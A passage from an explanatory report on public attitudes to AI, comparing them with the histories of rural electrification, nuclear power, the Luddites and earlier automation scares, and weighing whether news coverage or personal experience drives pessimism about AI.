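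Nye also stresses that private power lasted. In 1978 private plants had more than five times the capacity of public ones, and Americans had long since stopped arguing about ownership. The campaign may have contributed to that, for instance by making public ownership sound foreign. Nobody knows how many more towns would have bought out their suppliers without it. But private companies already dominated when the campaign began, so their later dominance is weak evidence that it worked.

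Heavy regulation didn't turn people against electricity either. The household price fell by another third between 1932 and 1941, and public bodies built half of the new generating capacity after 1933. The most hostile laws the electricity industry ever faced brought power to millions of farms it had declined to serve, whereas Huang and Ng fear that hostile laws will slow AI's benefits.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

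Farm families could see electricity's benefits without having them explained. They got light, pumped water, refrigeration and easier washing, and Lewis (2018), in *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960*, finds that fewer of their babies died. AI helps many people with everyday tasks, and half of Americans call it good for them personally. But its largest promised gains, such as new medicines and faster growth, would reach people through companies and governments, and households can't easily check how much they have received.

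Electricity mostly spared families unpaid work. It shortened washing and milking, and the families who bought it kept the time they saved. Lewis and Severnini find that farm employment rose in the short run as power reached rural counties. Electric motors did replace paid workers in factories, but a family didn't have to accept a layoff to get an electric iron. AI, by contrast, is best known for doing work that employers now pay people to do, so the savings go first to the employer.

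People could also see the new jobs that electricity created. The United States had about 1,200 electricians in 1880, 15,000 in 1890, 50,717 in 1900 and 212,964 in 1920. A labourer worried about his son's future could watch an electrician wiring the house next door, whereas the jobs that AI may create are still hard to picture.

Households also had time to decide. Twenty-five years after Edison's first station opened, 8% of American homes had electricity, and it took another 25 years to reach two-thirds. Engineers had decades to make wiring safer, and cautious families had decades to watch their neighbours use it. Generative AI reached about half the population of many countries within three years. If fear fades mainly through watching other people use a technology without harm, the public has had much less time for that with AI, and its makers keep changing what it can do.

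Households could decide when to connect to electricity once a line came near, but an office worker whose employer installs AI has no such choice. The fear of 1889 also had a physical remedy, because a city could cut down the wires and bury them, whereas a threat to people's wages can't be removed that way.

Some of these differences count against AI's promoters, but fast adoption might help them, because any benefits could come sooner than electricity's did to American farms. Together, the differences make electricity a poor guide to whether good publicity can win acceptance for AI.

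### Evidence that could settle it

Historians judge public acceptance of electricity mainly from purchases. George Gallup's first national poll appeared in 1935, when two-thirds of American homes already had power, so nobody knows what share of New Yorkers feared electricity in 1889 or for how long. A family might also have bought electric light while distrusting the company that sold it, and the politics of the 1930s suggest that many did.

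The REA's travelling show offers a better chance to measure the effect of promotion alone. It crossed the country stop by stop in 1939 and 1940, and cooperatives recorded their members' electricity use. If farms near the early stops increased their use faster than similar farms that paid the same prices but hadn't yet been reached by the show, the difference would be a fair estimate of its effect. The model homes of the 1920s might allow a similar comparison between towns, if company archives give opening dates and monthly connections.

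A state could test whether promotion alone makes people more favorable to AI by offering AI tutoring or cheaper legal help in some counties a year before the rest. During that year, it could advertise the service in some of the counties still waiting for it, and poll residents throughout the state. If opinion improved as much in the counties that saw only the advertisements as in those that got the service, people like Huang would have a strong case. If it improved only where people had used the service, the history of rural electrification would look like the better guide.

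## What happened with nuclear power and earlier fears of automation

Nuclear power shows what can happen when a technology has a wonderful story but disappoints. Electricity's history can't show this, since Americans accepted it partly because they could afford it and see what it did. A US president presented the optimistic story about nuclear power to the United Nations, and within 35 years most people in several rich countries opposed new plants. Older fears of machines were instead pessimistic stories about work, some of which came true while others faded within a few years.

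### Atoms for Peace

In *Atoms for Peace* (1953), Eisenhower told the UN General Assembly that the United States had set off 42 test explosions and that its atomic bombs were now more than 25 times as powerful as the first ones. He then proposed that governments give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for farming, medicine and electricity in "power-starved areas". He wanted people to begin losing their fear of the atom sooner. In *Nuclear denial and the nuclear renaissance campaign*, Almiron, Khozyainova and Freixes, who are critics of nuclear power, call the speech the first step in a huge public relations effort to repair the atom's image after Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

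In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told science writers that their children would have electricity "too cheap to meter". He also expected great famines to end and people to live far longer. Defenders of the industry later said he had meant fusion, which was still secret, rather than the fission that powers today's reactors. *Too Cheap to Meter*, a history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's historian, Thomas Wellock, finds nothing in Strauss's papers to support that. When a radio interviewer asked Strauss about commercial power from "atomic piles", or fission reactors, days after the speech, he said unmetered power might be close at hand.

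Power companies disliked the promise from the start. The president of Cleveland Electric Illuminating called it "a myth" because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Even if uranium were free, customers would still have to pay for the reactor, the wires and the staff. The trade magazine *Electrical World* called it a "delusion" that would make it harder to explain electricity costs to customers.

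Wellock quotes a former commissioner, James Ramey, who thought nobody had taken Strauss very seriously. If Ramey was right, disappointment with Strauss's promise can't explain much of the later hostility to nuclear power. But opponents quoted "too cheap to meter" for decades, and in 2003 the chairman of the industry's main lobby group said the phrase had "plagued" nuclear power since the early days. AI executives who promise "radical abundance" may be giving their critics a similar line.

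### How Gamson and Modigliani tracked the argument

The sociologists William Gamson and Andre Modigliani published the classic study of public discourse about nuclear power in 1989. They examined television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and syndicated opinion columns from 1945 to the aftermath of the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, focusing on periods when nuclear power was in the news. They sorted this material into "packages", each with a central frame and the metaphors, examples and slogans that evoked it. They then compared the history of these packages with decades of opinion polls.

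The "progress" package presented nuclear power as part of society's commitment to technology and growth. One argument in it was that people might still be using kerosene lamps if the electric chair had come before the electric light. In the "runaway" package, people had released a force they couldn't control and would sooner or later suffer for it. In "devil's bargain", the benefits were real but terrible harm would follow, so someone could believe most of the progress story and still dread the result. Other packages concerned energy independence, secretive companies, high costs and the case for solar power and other small-scale sources.

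The same package can support a position for or against, a point Nisbet (2009) makes in *Communicating Climate Change* about all the frames that grew out of the study. Supporters had promised that nuclear power would make the economy more competitive, and in the 1970s the Union of Concerned Scientists used the same frame to argue that it was "not cost-effective". Consumer advocates meanwhile attacked the industry as a "powerful special interest".

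For about two decades after Hiroshima, nuclear power was almost always presented as a story of progress. A partial meltdown at the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966 drew little coverage, and Gamson and Modigliani thought this was because journalists had no other familiar way to tell the story. Journalists had several by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. Less than two weeks earlier, cinemas had begun showing *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a power company covering up a near-meltdown. The plant operator's spokesmen also contradicted the regulators. One said there was "absolutely no risk of a meltdown", and soon afterwards the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declared that one was possible, according to *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, a research fellow's essay.

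Gamson and Modigliani argued that the changing packages help explain four patterns in the polls. Support fell before Three Mile Island, recovered once the burst of publicity ended, and was always weaker for a plant in one's own community than for nuclear power in general. The relationship between age and support also changed between the 1950s and the 1980s.

They treated news coverage and public opinion as parallel systems in which people work out what an issue means, and each influences the other. They did not conclude that the media had changed people's minds. Readers combine what journalists tell them with their own experience and conversations. Journalists choose images they expect readers to recognise, and they depend on officials, companies and campaigners for material.

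That caution was sensible, since nobody could run a randomized experiment on how *The China Syndrome* affected national opinion. Public discussion can also change because new people join it. Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues (2025), in *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence*, studied 3.8 million tweets from the two months after ChatGPT's launch. The conversation grew more critical mainly because sceptics joined later, while early enthusiasts mostly didn't change their views. Something similar may have happened to nuclear power in the 1970s, when consumer and environmental groups took up the subject. Gamson and Modigliani therefore needed polls as well as cartoons to tell whether public opinion had changed.

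### Accidents and opinion

Polls give conflicting evidence about how much the Three Mile Island accident changed public opinion on nuclear power. Just before the accident, the polling firm Cambridge Reports found 53% of Americans in favour of more nuclear plants and 29% against, and afterwards opponents became a majority for the first time, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Nuclear Power in America*. But when the same firm asked people how the accident had affected their views, 42% said it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power and another 42% said it hadn't affected them, according to HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls, concluded that support had not eroded.

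Much of the disagreement probably comes from timing and wording. A review written soon after the accident would have included the rebound that Gamson and Modigliani describe. The longest series of polls shows a large majority in favour before Three Mile Island, ambivalence after it and firm opposition after Chernobyl, according to the American Physical Society's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*. In March 1999, 60% opposed building more plants and 26% were in favour.

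Opposition to local nuclear plants hardened before the Three Mile Island accident. In October 1978, the pollster Louis Harris found that 56% of people opposed a plant in their own community and 35% supported one. This was a sharp reversal of earlier findings, according to the review in Resources. Yet at about that time, most Americans still wanted more plants built somewhere. Data centres, which neighbours have also opposed, may be AI's closest equivalent to nuclear plants.

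After the Three Mile Island accident, opposition to nuclear power rose sharply in Canada and Sweden but hardly moved in Japan and West Germany. In France it fell, if anything, even though 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic, according to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*.

### Costs and governments

American utilities lost interest in nuclear reactors before most Americans did. The 1973 oil embargo and the recession that followed pushed up inflation and interest rates, and forecasts of electricity demand fell sharply. New safety regulations came next, and the Three Mile Island accident happened only after that, according to GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. By the end of September 1974, utilities had deferred 70 reactors and cancelled nine, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 6*. Reactors suffered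 more than other power plants because their high construction costs and long building times made borrowing for them especially expensive.

In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission forecast at least 825 gigawatts of American nuclear capacity by 2000, but the country had about 100 by then. Utilities ordered 253 reactors but never finished nearly half of them. They cancelled 71 before construction began and abandoned another 50 partly built, according to a tally by the antinuclear group Beyond Nuclear in The Christian Science Monitor's *The bumpy road to nuclear energy*.

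Leonard Rifas, who has studied editorial cartoons about nuclear power, points out that the antinuclear movement won tighter regulations, which made plants more expensive to build and run. But the wave of plant deferrals in 1974 came while public opinion was still favourable, so hostile stories can't have started the decline.

The best evidence that neither stories nor accidents have a simple effect comes from Europe. Koopmans and Duyvendak, in *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue*, compared public opinion with what governments had built. The opinion figures below are the percentage of people who found nuclear power's risks unacceptable minus the percentage who found it worthwhile, so a positive number means opponents led. The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.

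| Country | Opponents' lead, 1978 | Opponents' lead, 1987 | Share of 1974 nuclear plans achieved by 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 12 | 6 | 132% |
| France | 2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | 10 | 84% |
| Germany | 11 | 19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | 1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | 26 | 27 | 11% |
| Italy | −24 | 46 | 0% |
| Denmark | −3 | 49 | 0% |

In 1978 the Belgians and the French were more hostile to nuclear power than the Italians and the Danes. Ten years later Belgium and France had built more nuclear power than they planned, Italy and Denmark had none, and opinion had shifted to match. Antinuclear campaigners used much the same slogans and symbols everywhere, so Koopmans and Duyvendak doubt that better messages explain the difference. They think attitudes depended on whether the protests succeeded, because people went on seeing nuclear power as a problem where protest stopped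 plants but came to regard the plants as a fact of life where it failed.

Their account of Chernobyl is similar. German officials forbade children to play on the grass on their side of a bridge over the Rhine, while French officials on the other side declared very similar lettuces harmless. After the accident, protest surged in Germany, where 80,000 people had demonstrated against a planned reprocessing plant less than a month earlier. In France, where every major party backed nuclear power, the anti-nuclear movement was already weak and remained so.

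Two polls nine years apart can't establish whether public opinion or policy changed first. Italy is a poor fit for the idea that policy came first, because Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in November 1987 and public hostility helped to close the plants. Britain, by contrast, cut its programme for reasons inside the industry. Still, the comparison supports the view that people react to who makes the decisions, though some of the acceptance in France may have been resignation, which advocates of that view would not welcome.

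Nuclear power has also recovered some support. The National Academies' *Understanding the Societal Challenges Facing Nuclear Power* (2022) reports that in the 2000s, supporters in Britain and the United States slowly raised public acceptance by presenting it as an answer to climate change and insecure energy supplies. Ainsworth (2026) describes how people came to talk of a technology once linked with catastrophe as necessary for cutting carbon emissions. A better story can therefore help, at least when it offers to solve a problem people already have, but it isn't enough to get reactors built. The National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023) describes public acceptance and cost control as each necessary but insufficient.

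### The Luddites

Early in 1812, masked men with pistols, hammers and clubs broke into a house at Lenton, near Nottingham, and destroyed five stocking frames. The owner, George Ball, was himself a framework-knitter. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* quotes a poster offering a £200 reward for the culprits, perhaps £12,500 in today's money.

The stocking frame was more than two centuries old by then. Knitters around Nottingham objected mostly to employers who used frames to make shoddy goods at low wages. Croppers in Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of finished cloth with heavy shears, complained instead about new machines that could do their whole job. They had served seven-year apprenticeships and forecast that the machines would ruin them.

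They were right, as machines took over cropping within a generation. Hand-loom weavers, some of whom had joined the attacks in Lancashire, fared as badly. *A New Industrial Revolution* (Kishtainy, 2025) explains that the spinning jenny had first made weavers better off, since cheap yarn made cloth cheaper and increased demand for weavers. Then the power loom mechanised weaving. Friedrich Engels found weavers in Manchester working 18 hours a day for collapsing wages. Britain had around 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in the 1820s and about 40,000 by 1850.

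The government sent about 12,000 soldiers to the Midlands and the north against the Luddites, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Lord Byron was one of the few who spoke against the harsher law. Parliament had restricted some cloth-finishing machines since the 16th century but repealed those laws in 1809, so the croppers were partly trying to enforce a ban that the state had just dropped.

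A Transformer article argues that the Luddites lost because they were few and most people stood to gain. Britain employed as many as a million people in textiles, but active Luddites never numbered more than the low thousands, and everyone who bought clothes benefited from cheaper cloth. The article predicts that opposition to AI will fail similarly, since cheaper legal advice will please more people than it hurts. But it concedes that the lawyers, doctors and writers who now feel threatened have far more political influence than croppers did.

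Over two centuries, the optimists of 1812 were right about the country as a whole. Kishtainy attributes this partly to new tasks that machines couldn't do, such as those of engineers, telephone operators and eventually software designers. Those jobs became plentiful only in the second half of the 19th century, too late to help the croppers of 1812.

### The 1930s

In a 1930 essay on the economic prospects of his readers' grandchildren, the British economist John Maynard Keynes popularised the term "technological unemployment" for unemployment that arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it a new disease but also "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought that within a hundred years living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher, and people might work 15 hours a week.

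Keynes's 1930 essay was an optimistic story that included a warning. Its forecast for living standards has held up well, as income per person is now roughly five times its 1930 level in Britain and more than seven times in the United States. Its forecast of shorter working hours has not held up, since a full-time job still takes most of the week.

American pessimists were much gloomier, and by 1933 about a quarter of the workforce had no job and many blamed machines. The technocracy movement, led by engineers who wanted experts to run the economy, was famous for a few months that winter for claiming that machinery had made the old system of wages and prices unworkable. In April the Senate passed a bill by Hugo Black of Alabama that aimed to share out the remaining work by barring goods from interstate trade if the workers producing them worked more than 30 hours a week. President Roosevelt's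 administration preferred a different plan, and the House never passed the bill.

Roosevelt's substitute let industries write codes on pay, hours and output. Some codes came close to rationing machinery. The cotton textile code, for example, limited mills to running their machines for two 40-hour shifts a week. The Supreme Court struck the system down in 1935. Congress then passed more lasting laws, creating unemployment insurance in 1935 and a minimum wage and an eventual 40-hour week in 1938. It was responding to the Depression as a whole, so fear of machines was only part of the reason for these laws.

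Most economists now blame the unemployment of the 1930s mainly on a collapse in spending. Workers were right that new machines were being introduced, and productivity did rise quickly. But unemployment fell to about 1% in 1944, with the machines still in use, when heavy government spending kept factories busy.

### The automation scare of the 1960s

Fear of automation came back after the recession of 1960–61, when American unemployment reached 7%. President John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that the major domestic challenge of the decade was to keep full employment while automation was replacing men. The economist Robert Shiller studies stories about machines taking all the work as a recurring type.

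That March he signed the Manpower Development and Training Act, which paid for retraining and gave trainees an allowance. The programme first targeted experienced workers who had lost their jobs to machines. As unemployment fell, those workers became harder to find, and officials shifted the programme towards young and poor people who had never had a steady job. It had enrolled around two million people by the time Congress replaced it in 1973. The economist Orley Ashenfelter, comparing people who trained in 1964 with other workers, estimated that training raised men's earnings by $150 to $500 a year at first and by perhaps half as much after five years. Women gained $300 to $600 a year, and their gains lasted. The programme helped, but it was far too small to have prevented mass unemployment in a workforce of more than 70 million.

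A much more radical forecast reached President Lyndon Johnson in March 1964. *The Triple Revolution*, a memorandum whose authors included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal, argued that computers combined with self-regulating machines would soon produce almost unlimited goods with less and less human labour. It proposed that the government guarantee every family an adequate income as a right, because wages would no longer be a workable way to share out what the economy produced. Amodei has a similar worry, that growth may become easy and redistribution hard.

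Johnson didn't adopt the idea. Congress instead created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members included the economist Robert Solow, the union leader Walter Reuther and the head of IBM, Thomas Watson Jr. In 1966 it reported that unemployment had been high in recent years mainly because spending had grown too slowly, not because of machines. If output per worker rises by 3% a year and the workforce grows by 2%, spending has to grow by about 5% to keep unemployment from rising.

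By then spending had caught up, helped by a large tax cut in 1964 and then the Vietnam War. Unemployment was below 4% when the commission reported, and American employers added about 12 million jobs between 1964 and 1969. The forecast in *The Triple Revolution* was wrong for its time. The government never provided the guaranteed income the document proposed, so that policy can't explain why the forecast failed.

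The commission still proposed half a million public service jobs for people whom private employers wouldn't hire, a minimum income for poor families and two free years of education after high school. Congress passed little of this. President Richard Nixon's plan for a minimum family income passed the House but failed in the Senate, and by then people were arguing about welfare and hardly mentioned automation.

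The commission's best-known line was "Technology eliminates jobs, not work." That was a fair description of the 1960s economy, but people who lose their jobs to technology don't always get the new work, as the croppers' experience suggests.

### Which fears have stopped a technology

Fears about safety stopped nuclear power in Denmark and Italy, but fears about job losses have mostly not stopped the adoption of new machines. In 1812, Britain sent soldiers against workers who were breaking machines. In the 20th century, fears about jobs led to shorter hours, unemployment pay and training. The 1930s textile code came closest to a ban in the American cases, and it lasted less than two years.

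A likely reason is that a labour-saving machine benefits many people. Banning it would raise prices for everyone, while retraining workers costs each taxpayer little. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal or gas, so a country with those fuels can reject nuclear power without visibly giving anything up. If this is right, Huang and Ng have less to fear from pessimistic stories about jobs than from stories about danger, or from buildings that people don't want nearby.

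Pessimism about AI and jobs has come at an unusual time, though. Americans worried about machines in the 1930s and 1960s, when many were out of work, and stopped worrying when jobs returned. In 2026 most expect AI to reduce the number of jobs even though unemployment is about 4%, so a recovery can't reassure them in the same way. Their fear may also rest more on what they expect than on what has happened to them.

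Lessons from a handful of famous cases also depend on which ones people remember. Historians write about the power loom because it was widely adopted. A machine that a guild or town council suppressed early may have left no trace, which makes workers' resistance look more hopeless than it was. Hopeful stories have the same problem, since few people now recall the *Savannah*, a nuclear-powered merchant ship that the United States built to promote Atoms for Peace and retired after about a decade. A fairer test would list every invention that newspapers praised or feared in a single year, say 1900, and track what happened to each.

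## Whether pessimism about AI comes from news coverage or from experience

How companies and governments can respond to pessimism about AI depends on its source. If it comes from journalists dwelling on harm, more hopeful stories could reduce it. But some people may be pessimistic because of their own experiences. Their employer may have stopped hiring, or a chatbot may have replaced a helpline and failed to help them. More hopeful stories won't do much to change their minds, because those experiences will continue.

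News coverage and experience overlap as causes of pessimism about AI. Few people have lost a job to AI themselves, so most people know about such losses only second-hand. A student who reads that firms in her field have stopped hiring graduates is learning about other people's experience from the news. More positive coverage would not change her mind unless it left out the fact that firms had stopped hiring.

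### The tone of the coverage

Several large studies found that most news coverage of AI is positive, which makes it less likely that journalists frightened the public. CARMA, a media-monitoring company, judged 57% of 12,000 articles published by 500 outlets worldwide in 2025 to be positive, according to Middle East AI News' *Global AI coverage is optimistic, but audiences more cautious*. Chief executives appeared more often than any other group of commentators and were the most consistently positive. CARMA also surveyed 6,300 people in 19 markets and found that coverage overstated the public's excitement in most markets.

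Discussion of AI in health was also generally positive, and became more so in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used software to score the tone of 21,773 news articles, research press releases, videos and Reddit posts from that period. The risks they mentioned were mostly about wrong information. AI's promise is easiest to see in health, though, so coverage of jobs may differ.

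Business also shapes what journalists write about. *Reframing Big Data and AI in News Media* (2026) lists "technology as business" among six main narratives in English and Spanish news. In Denmark, Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) advised journalists to quote more kinds of people, check whether AI's promised benefits appear in practice, and give more space to barriers and to companies that don't use it. This advice suggests that Danish business coverage wasn't already gloomy.

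*Disappointment or hype* found that three well-known American dailies took a cautious tone, which became more positive only when developers or sellers discussed their own tools. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* reports similar results for the *New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) studied 1,682 headlines from ten European and American newspapers and found that they became more negative after ChatGPT appeared. Its index of anxiety rose in regional papers but fell in national ones.

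These findings conflict less than they seem to. Headlines tend to be more dramatic than the articles under them, and elite dailies employ reporters who can question press releases. Coverage also varies by region, and *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) identifies a "cautionary bias" in North American news narratives. The idea that pessimism comes from news coverage is therefore most plausible in the United States, where the public is also unusually pessimistic.

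Coverage with a positive tone can still worry readers. Software that measures the writer's attitude to the technology would probably score a headline such as "Bank's new AI lets it run call centres with half the staff" as positive or neutral, but a call-centre worker would find it alarming. Several of the chief executives often quoted in 2025 predicted enormous job losses while praising their products. CARMA's 57% is good evidence that journalists weren't disparaging the technology, but weaker evidence that readers felt hopeful about work.

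### Which risks journalists cover

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, studied which harms of AI the news reports. They gathered 31,252 English-language articles about AI that outlets in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa published between January 2022 and October 2024. An OpenAI language model picked out the 20,935 that reported some effect of AI, good or bad. The researchers then had a model summarise the harmful effects and sort them into standard categories of risk.

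The most common category was socioeconomic and environmental risk, which includes job losses and inequality. Indian and Israeli outlets devoted a substantially smaller share of their articles to it than outlets in the other four countries. Israelis were unusually excited about AI in Pew's survey. This fits the media explanation, but editors also cater to their readers, and many Israelis work in technology.

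In the American results, right-leaning outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious users, and left-leaning outlets about socioeconomic and environmental harm, which matches Democrats' greater worry that AI will increase inequality. But people choose news that suits their politics, so the outlets may reflect this partisan difference more than they cause it. The researchers counted only risks and could not download many articles behind paywalls, so their figures don't measure the overall balance of good and bad news.

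### Following the same readers

Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) came closest to a direct test in *The next media-fueled moral technology panic*, questioning the same Dutch adults several times between January and October 2023. They expected to find a moral panic, a burst of public alarm in which news outlets and their audiences present something new as a threat to society.

The researchers collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from eleven Dutch newspapers and news sites, and software rated each sentence that mentioned it. An article's tone was its share of positive sentences minus its share of negative ones. For each outlet, the researchers multiplied the number of days a week a person read it by the number of ChatGPT articles it had published in the previous four weeks and by those articles' average tone. They added up the results to estimate the person's exposure. For example, someone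 who read one paper five days a week, with ten articles averaging −0.2, and a second paper two days a week, with twenty articles averaging +0.1, would score 5 × 10 × (−0.2) + 2 × 20 × 0.1 = −6, or mildly negative exposure.

News coverage made more people aware of ChatGPT. The researchers estimated that 54% of people with high exposure to the coverage would learn of it between one survey and the next, compared with 45% of people with low exposure. But the tone of the coverage made no detectable difference to whether people thought ChatGPT would make society better or worse. The best predictor of a person's opinion was their answer in the previous survey. The average answer on a seven-point scale was slightly negative throughout, at 3.58 at the start and 3.59 at the end.

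The study is better at ruling out large effects than small ones. A rough calculation from its figures suggests that a big difference in exposure to negative news shifted opinion by at most about an eighth of a point from one survey to the next. If that shift recurred each time, it could add up to about a third of a point, so news might still slowly make opinion more negative over several years.

The coverage was also fairly calm. The share of negative sentences fell during 2023, and Dubèl and colleagues concede that, because no panic occurred, they couldn't test the role journalists play in one. They asked about reading habits only once and didn't know which articles people had opened. Still, no evidence of comparable quality supports the media explanation.

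The timing gives some support to the view that pessimism comes from news coverage. American concern about AI jumped between 2022 and 2023, when the news was full of ChatGPT but few people had used it and AI had had little visible effect on employment, so personal experience is a poor explanation for the jump. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) reports a similar change in Switzerland, where people surveyed in 2023 accepted AI less than in 2022 and wanted more human control over it. The researchers suspect, but didn't test, that news about chatbots' errors and biases contributed and that different coverage in the country's language regions explains why some regions changed more than others.

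More recent figures point the other way. CARMA's study of early 2026, which covered 6,006 articles, found that public trust in AI had risen from 26% to 30% in a year, while signs of trust in AI in the coverage had fallen from 35% to 26%, according to Marketing-Interactive's *Public trust in AI rises as media becomes more sceptical, CARMA finds* (2026). If people simply absorbed the mood of what they read, we would expect public trust to have fallen too. However, opinion might lag behind the news by more than a few months, and a worldwide average can hide large variations.

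### How worry and news can go together by accident

Surveys that question people only once are much easier to misread. Pew found, for example, that people who have heard a lot about AI worry more about jobs, but such a link can arise even if the news worries nobody, as in the invented town below.

| | Follow AI news closely | Of those, worried | Rarely follow AI news | Of those, worried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
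| 100 office workers | 80 | 60 (75%) | 20 | 15 (75%) |
| 100 manual workers | 20 | 5 (25%) | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| All 200 | 100 | 65 (65%) | 100 | 35 (35%) |

In the bottom row, people who follow the news are almost twice as likely to worry as those who don't. But office workers are equally likely to worry whether or not they read about AI, and the same is true among manual workers, so the news has changed nobody's mind in this town. The gap appears because office workers have more reason to worry and, for the same reason, read more about AI.

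A researcher whose survey asked about occupation could compare office workers with each other and see the gap disappear. The researcher can't correct for something the survey didn't ask about, such as an anxious temperament. Someone who fears for her job may also start looking for articles about it, in which case the worry leads to the reading.

The link between media use and attitudes toward AI doesn't run in a consistent direction across surveys. In *Ingredients of a confusing cocktail* (2026), people who used more social media and more liberal news media had more positive opinions of AI, while people with better scientific knowledge had more negative ones. *In AI We Trust* reports a national survey of American adults in which the link between media diet and trust in those who manage AI differed between liberals and conservatives.

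### Using AI and disliking it

AI's promoters often hope that people will view it more favourably once they have tried it. Comparing users with non-users can't show whether this happens, because people who distrust a tool tend to avoid it, as Edelman's survey suggested. Users would therefore view AI more favourably than non-users even if using it had changed nobody's opinion.

American trends since 2025 give little support to the hope that people will view AI more favorably as they become familiar with it. Pew Research Center reported in June 2026 that more Americans were using chatbots while their views of AI tilted negative, and Quinnipiac University found the same in March. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 70% of adults call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64% in 2024. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31%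 in 2025 to 39% in 2026.

Wilkins (2026), in *The More People Learn About AI, the More They Want It Out*, infers from Gallup's two trends that learning about AI turns people against it. The inference is weak because the people who learned more may not be the people who turned against AI. The trends also haven't always moved together. The share of Americans who saw more harm than good in AI fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, while use was also growing quickly. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) found that use had risen substantially within a year across six countries, including the United States. Americans became more positive about AI in one period of rising use and more negative in the next, so something other than use must have changed.

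Users as a group can also become more negative without any user changing their mind, much as the Twitter conversation about ChatGPT became more negative when sceptics joined it. If employers and software companies have recently introduced AI to people who never wanted it, polls of users will show the same shift.

The best evidence against personal experience as the main cause is that Americans became much more pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs without reporting that AI affected their own lives more. The share who said AI affected their day-to-day lives a lot was 21% in both April 2025 and March 2026, while the share who said it didn't affect them at all rose from 14% to 17% (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Over the same eleven months, the share who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose by 14 points.

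Young adults provide the strongest evidence that pessimism about AI comes from experience. Gallup found that 47% of people aged 18 to 29 now think AI does more harm than good, up from 36% a year earlier. The share of them with no trust at all in businesses to use it responsibly rose from 29% to 41%, and the share expecting fewer jobs rose from 62% to 75%. Payroll records show that young workers are the group that has lost ground in jobs exposed to AI, so some of them may be describing their own job searches. But the share expecting fewer jobs also rose among people aged 45 to 59, from 75% to 84%, although employment of experienced workers in exposed jobs had held steady, so their growing pessimism must come mostly from expectations rather than experience.

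Growing respect for AI's abilities could be part of the reason. Compared with 2023, fewer Americans told Gallup that AI is worse than people at driving (down seven points), giving financial advice (down six) or giving medical advice (down five). People who didn't take chatbots seriously had no reason to fear that one would take an adviser's job. If this is right, impressive demonstrations of AI could make people more worried about work, even when they are presented with a hopeful message.

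How people see a product also depends on what they stand to gain or lose from it. Rauchfleisch and colleagues identified the occupations of many people who tweeted about ChatGPT in its first two months. Those with programming or mathematical skills tended to join the discussion early and praise it, while those who wrote for a living tended to join later and be more sceptical. AI can now do much more of programmers' work than it could then, so a repeat of the study might find their views closer to the writers'.

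Experiences from before AI seem to matter too. Low-income Americans were more likely than high-income ones to tell Edelman that generative AI would leave people like them behind. If direct exposure to AI explained this gap, it should be smaller or even reversed, because AI is best at the office tasks that tend to be better paid. Poorer Americans may be judging AI by how earlier economic changes affected them. A hopeful story about the technology wouldn't change that, though a rise in their pay might.

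People also distinguish between uses of AI, which would be unlikely if they had simply absorbed a general mood. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found more support where people think AI adds to human ability, as in medical diagnosis, and more scepticism where they think it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties, as in surveillance. Trust in an AI diagnosis may depend as much on trust in the health system as on the software's accuracy. The review also shows how little researchers know about where attitudes come from. Nearly 60% of the studies were surveys, and only 3.2%, or about eight, analysed news.

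### Why many other countries are more hopeful

People in most of the countries that Gallup polled feel more positive than negative about AI, and four explanations are common.

In China and India, incomes have risen several times over within a working lifetime, and new technology arrived along with better housing and better jobs, so it makes sense for people there to expect the same again. South Korea grew rich faster than almost any other country, yet its people were among the most likely in Pew's survey to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Memories of growth may make people feel better about AI in general without reassuring them about employment.

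In *Ingredients of a confusing cocktail*, trust predicted opinions of AI better than media use or knowledge did, and people who trusted AI companies and science were more positive. Edelman's international surveys have regularly recorded more trust in government and business in China and India than in the United States or Britain. People who expect the authorities to share the gains can see a forecast of rapid automation as good news. Some of the difference between countries may not be real, since people in authoritarian countries have reasons to be careful when a stranger asks about their government.

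Poorer countries may be more optimistic about AI partly because their populations are younger, and young people usually take to new technology first. But young Americans are now more negative about AI than the average adult, so youth alone doesn't produce optimism, though it may where young people expect to find good work.

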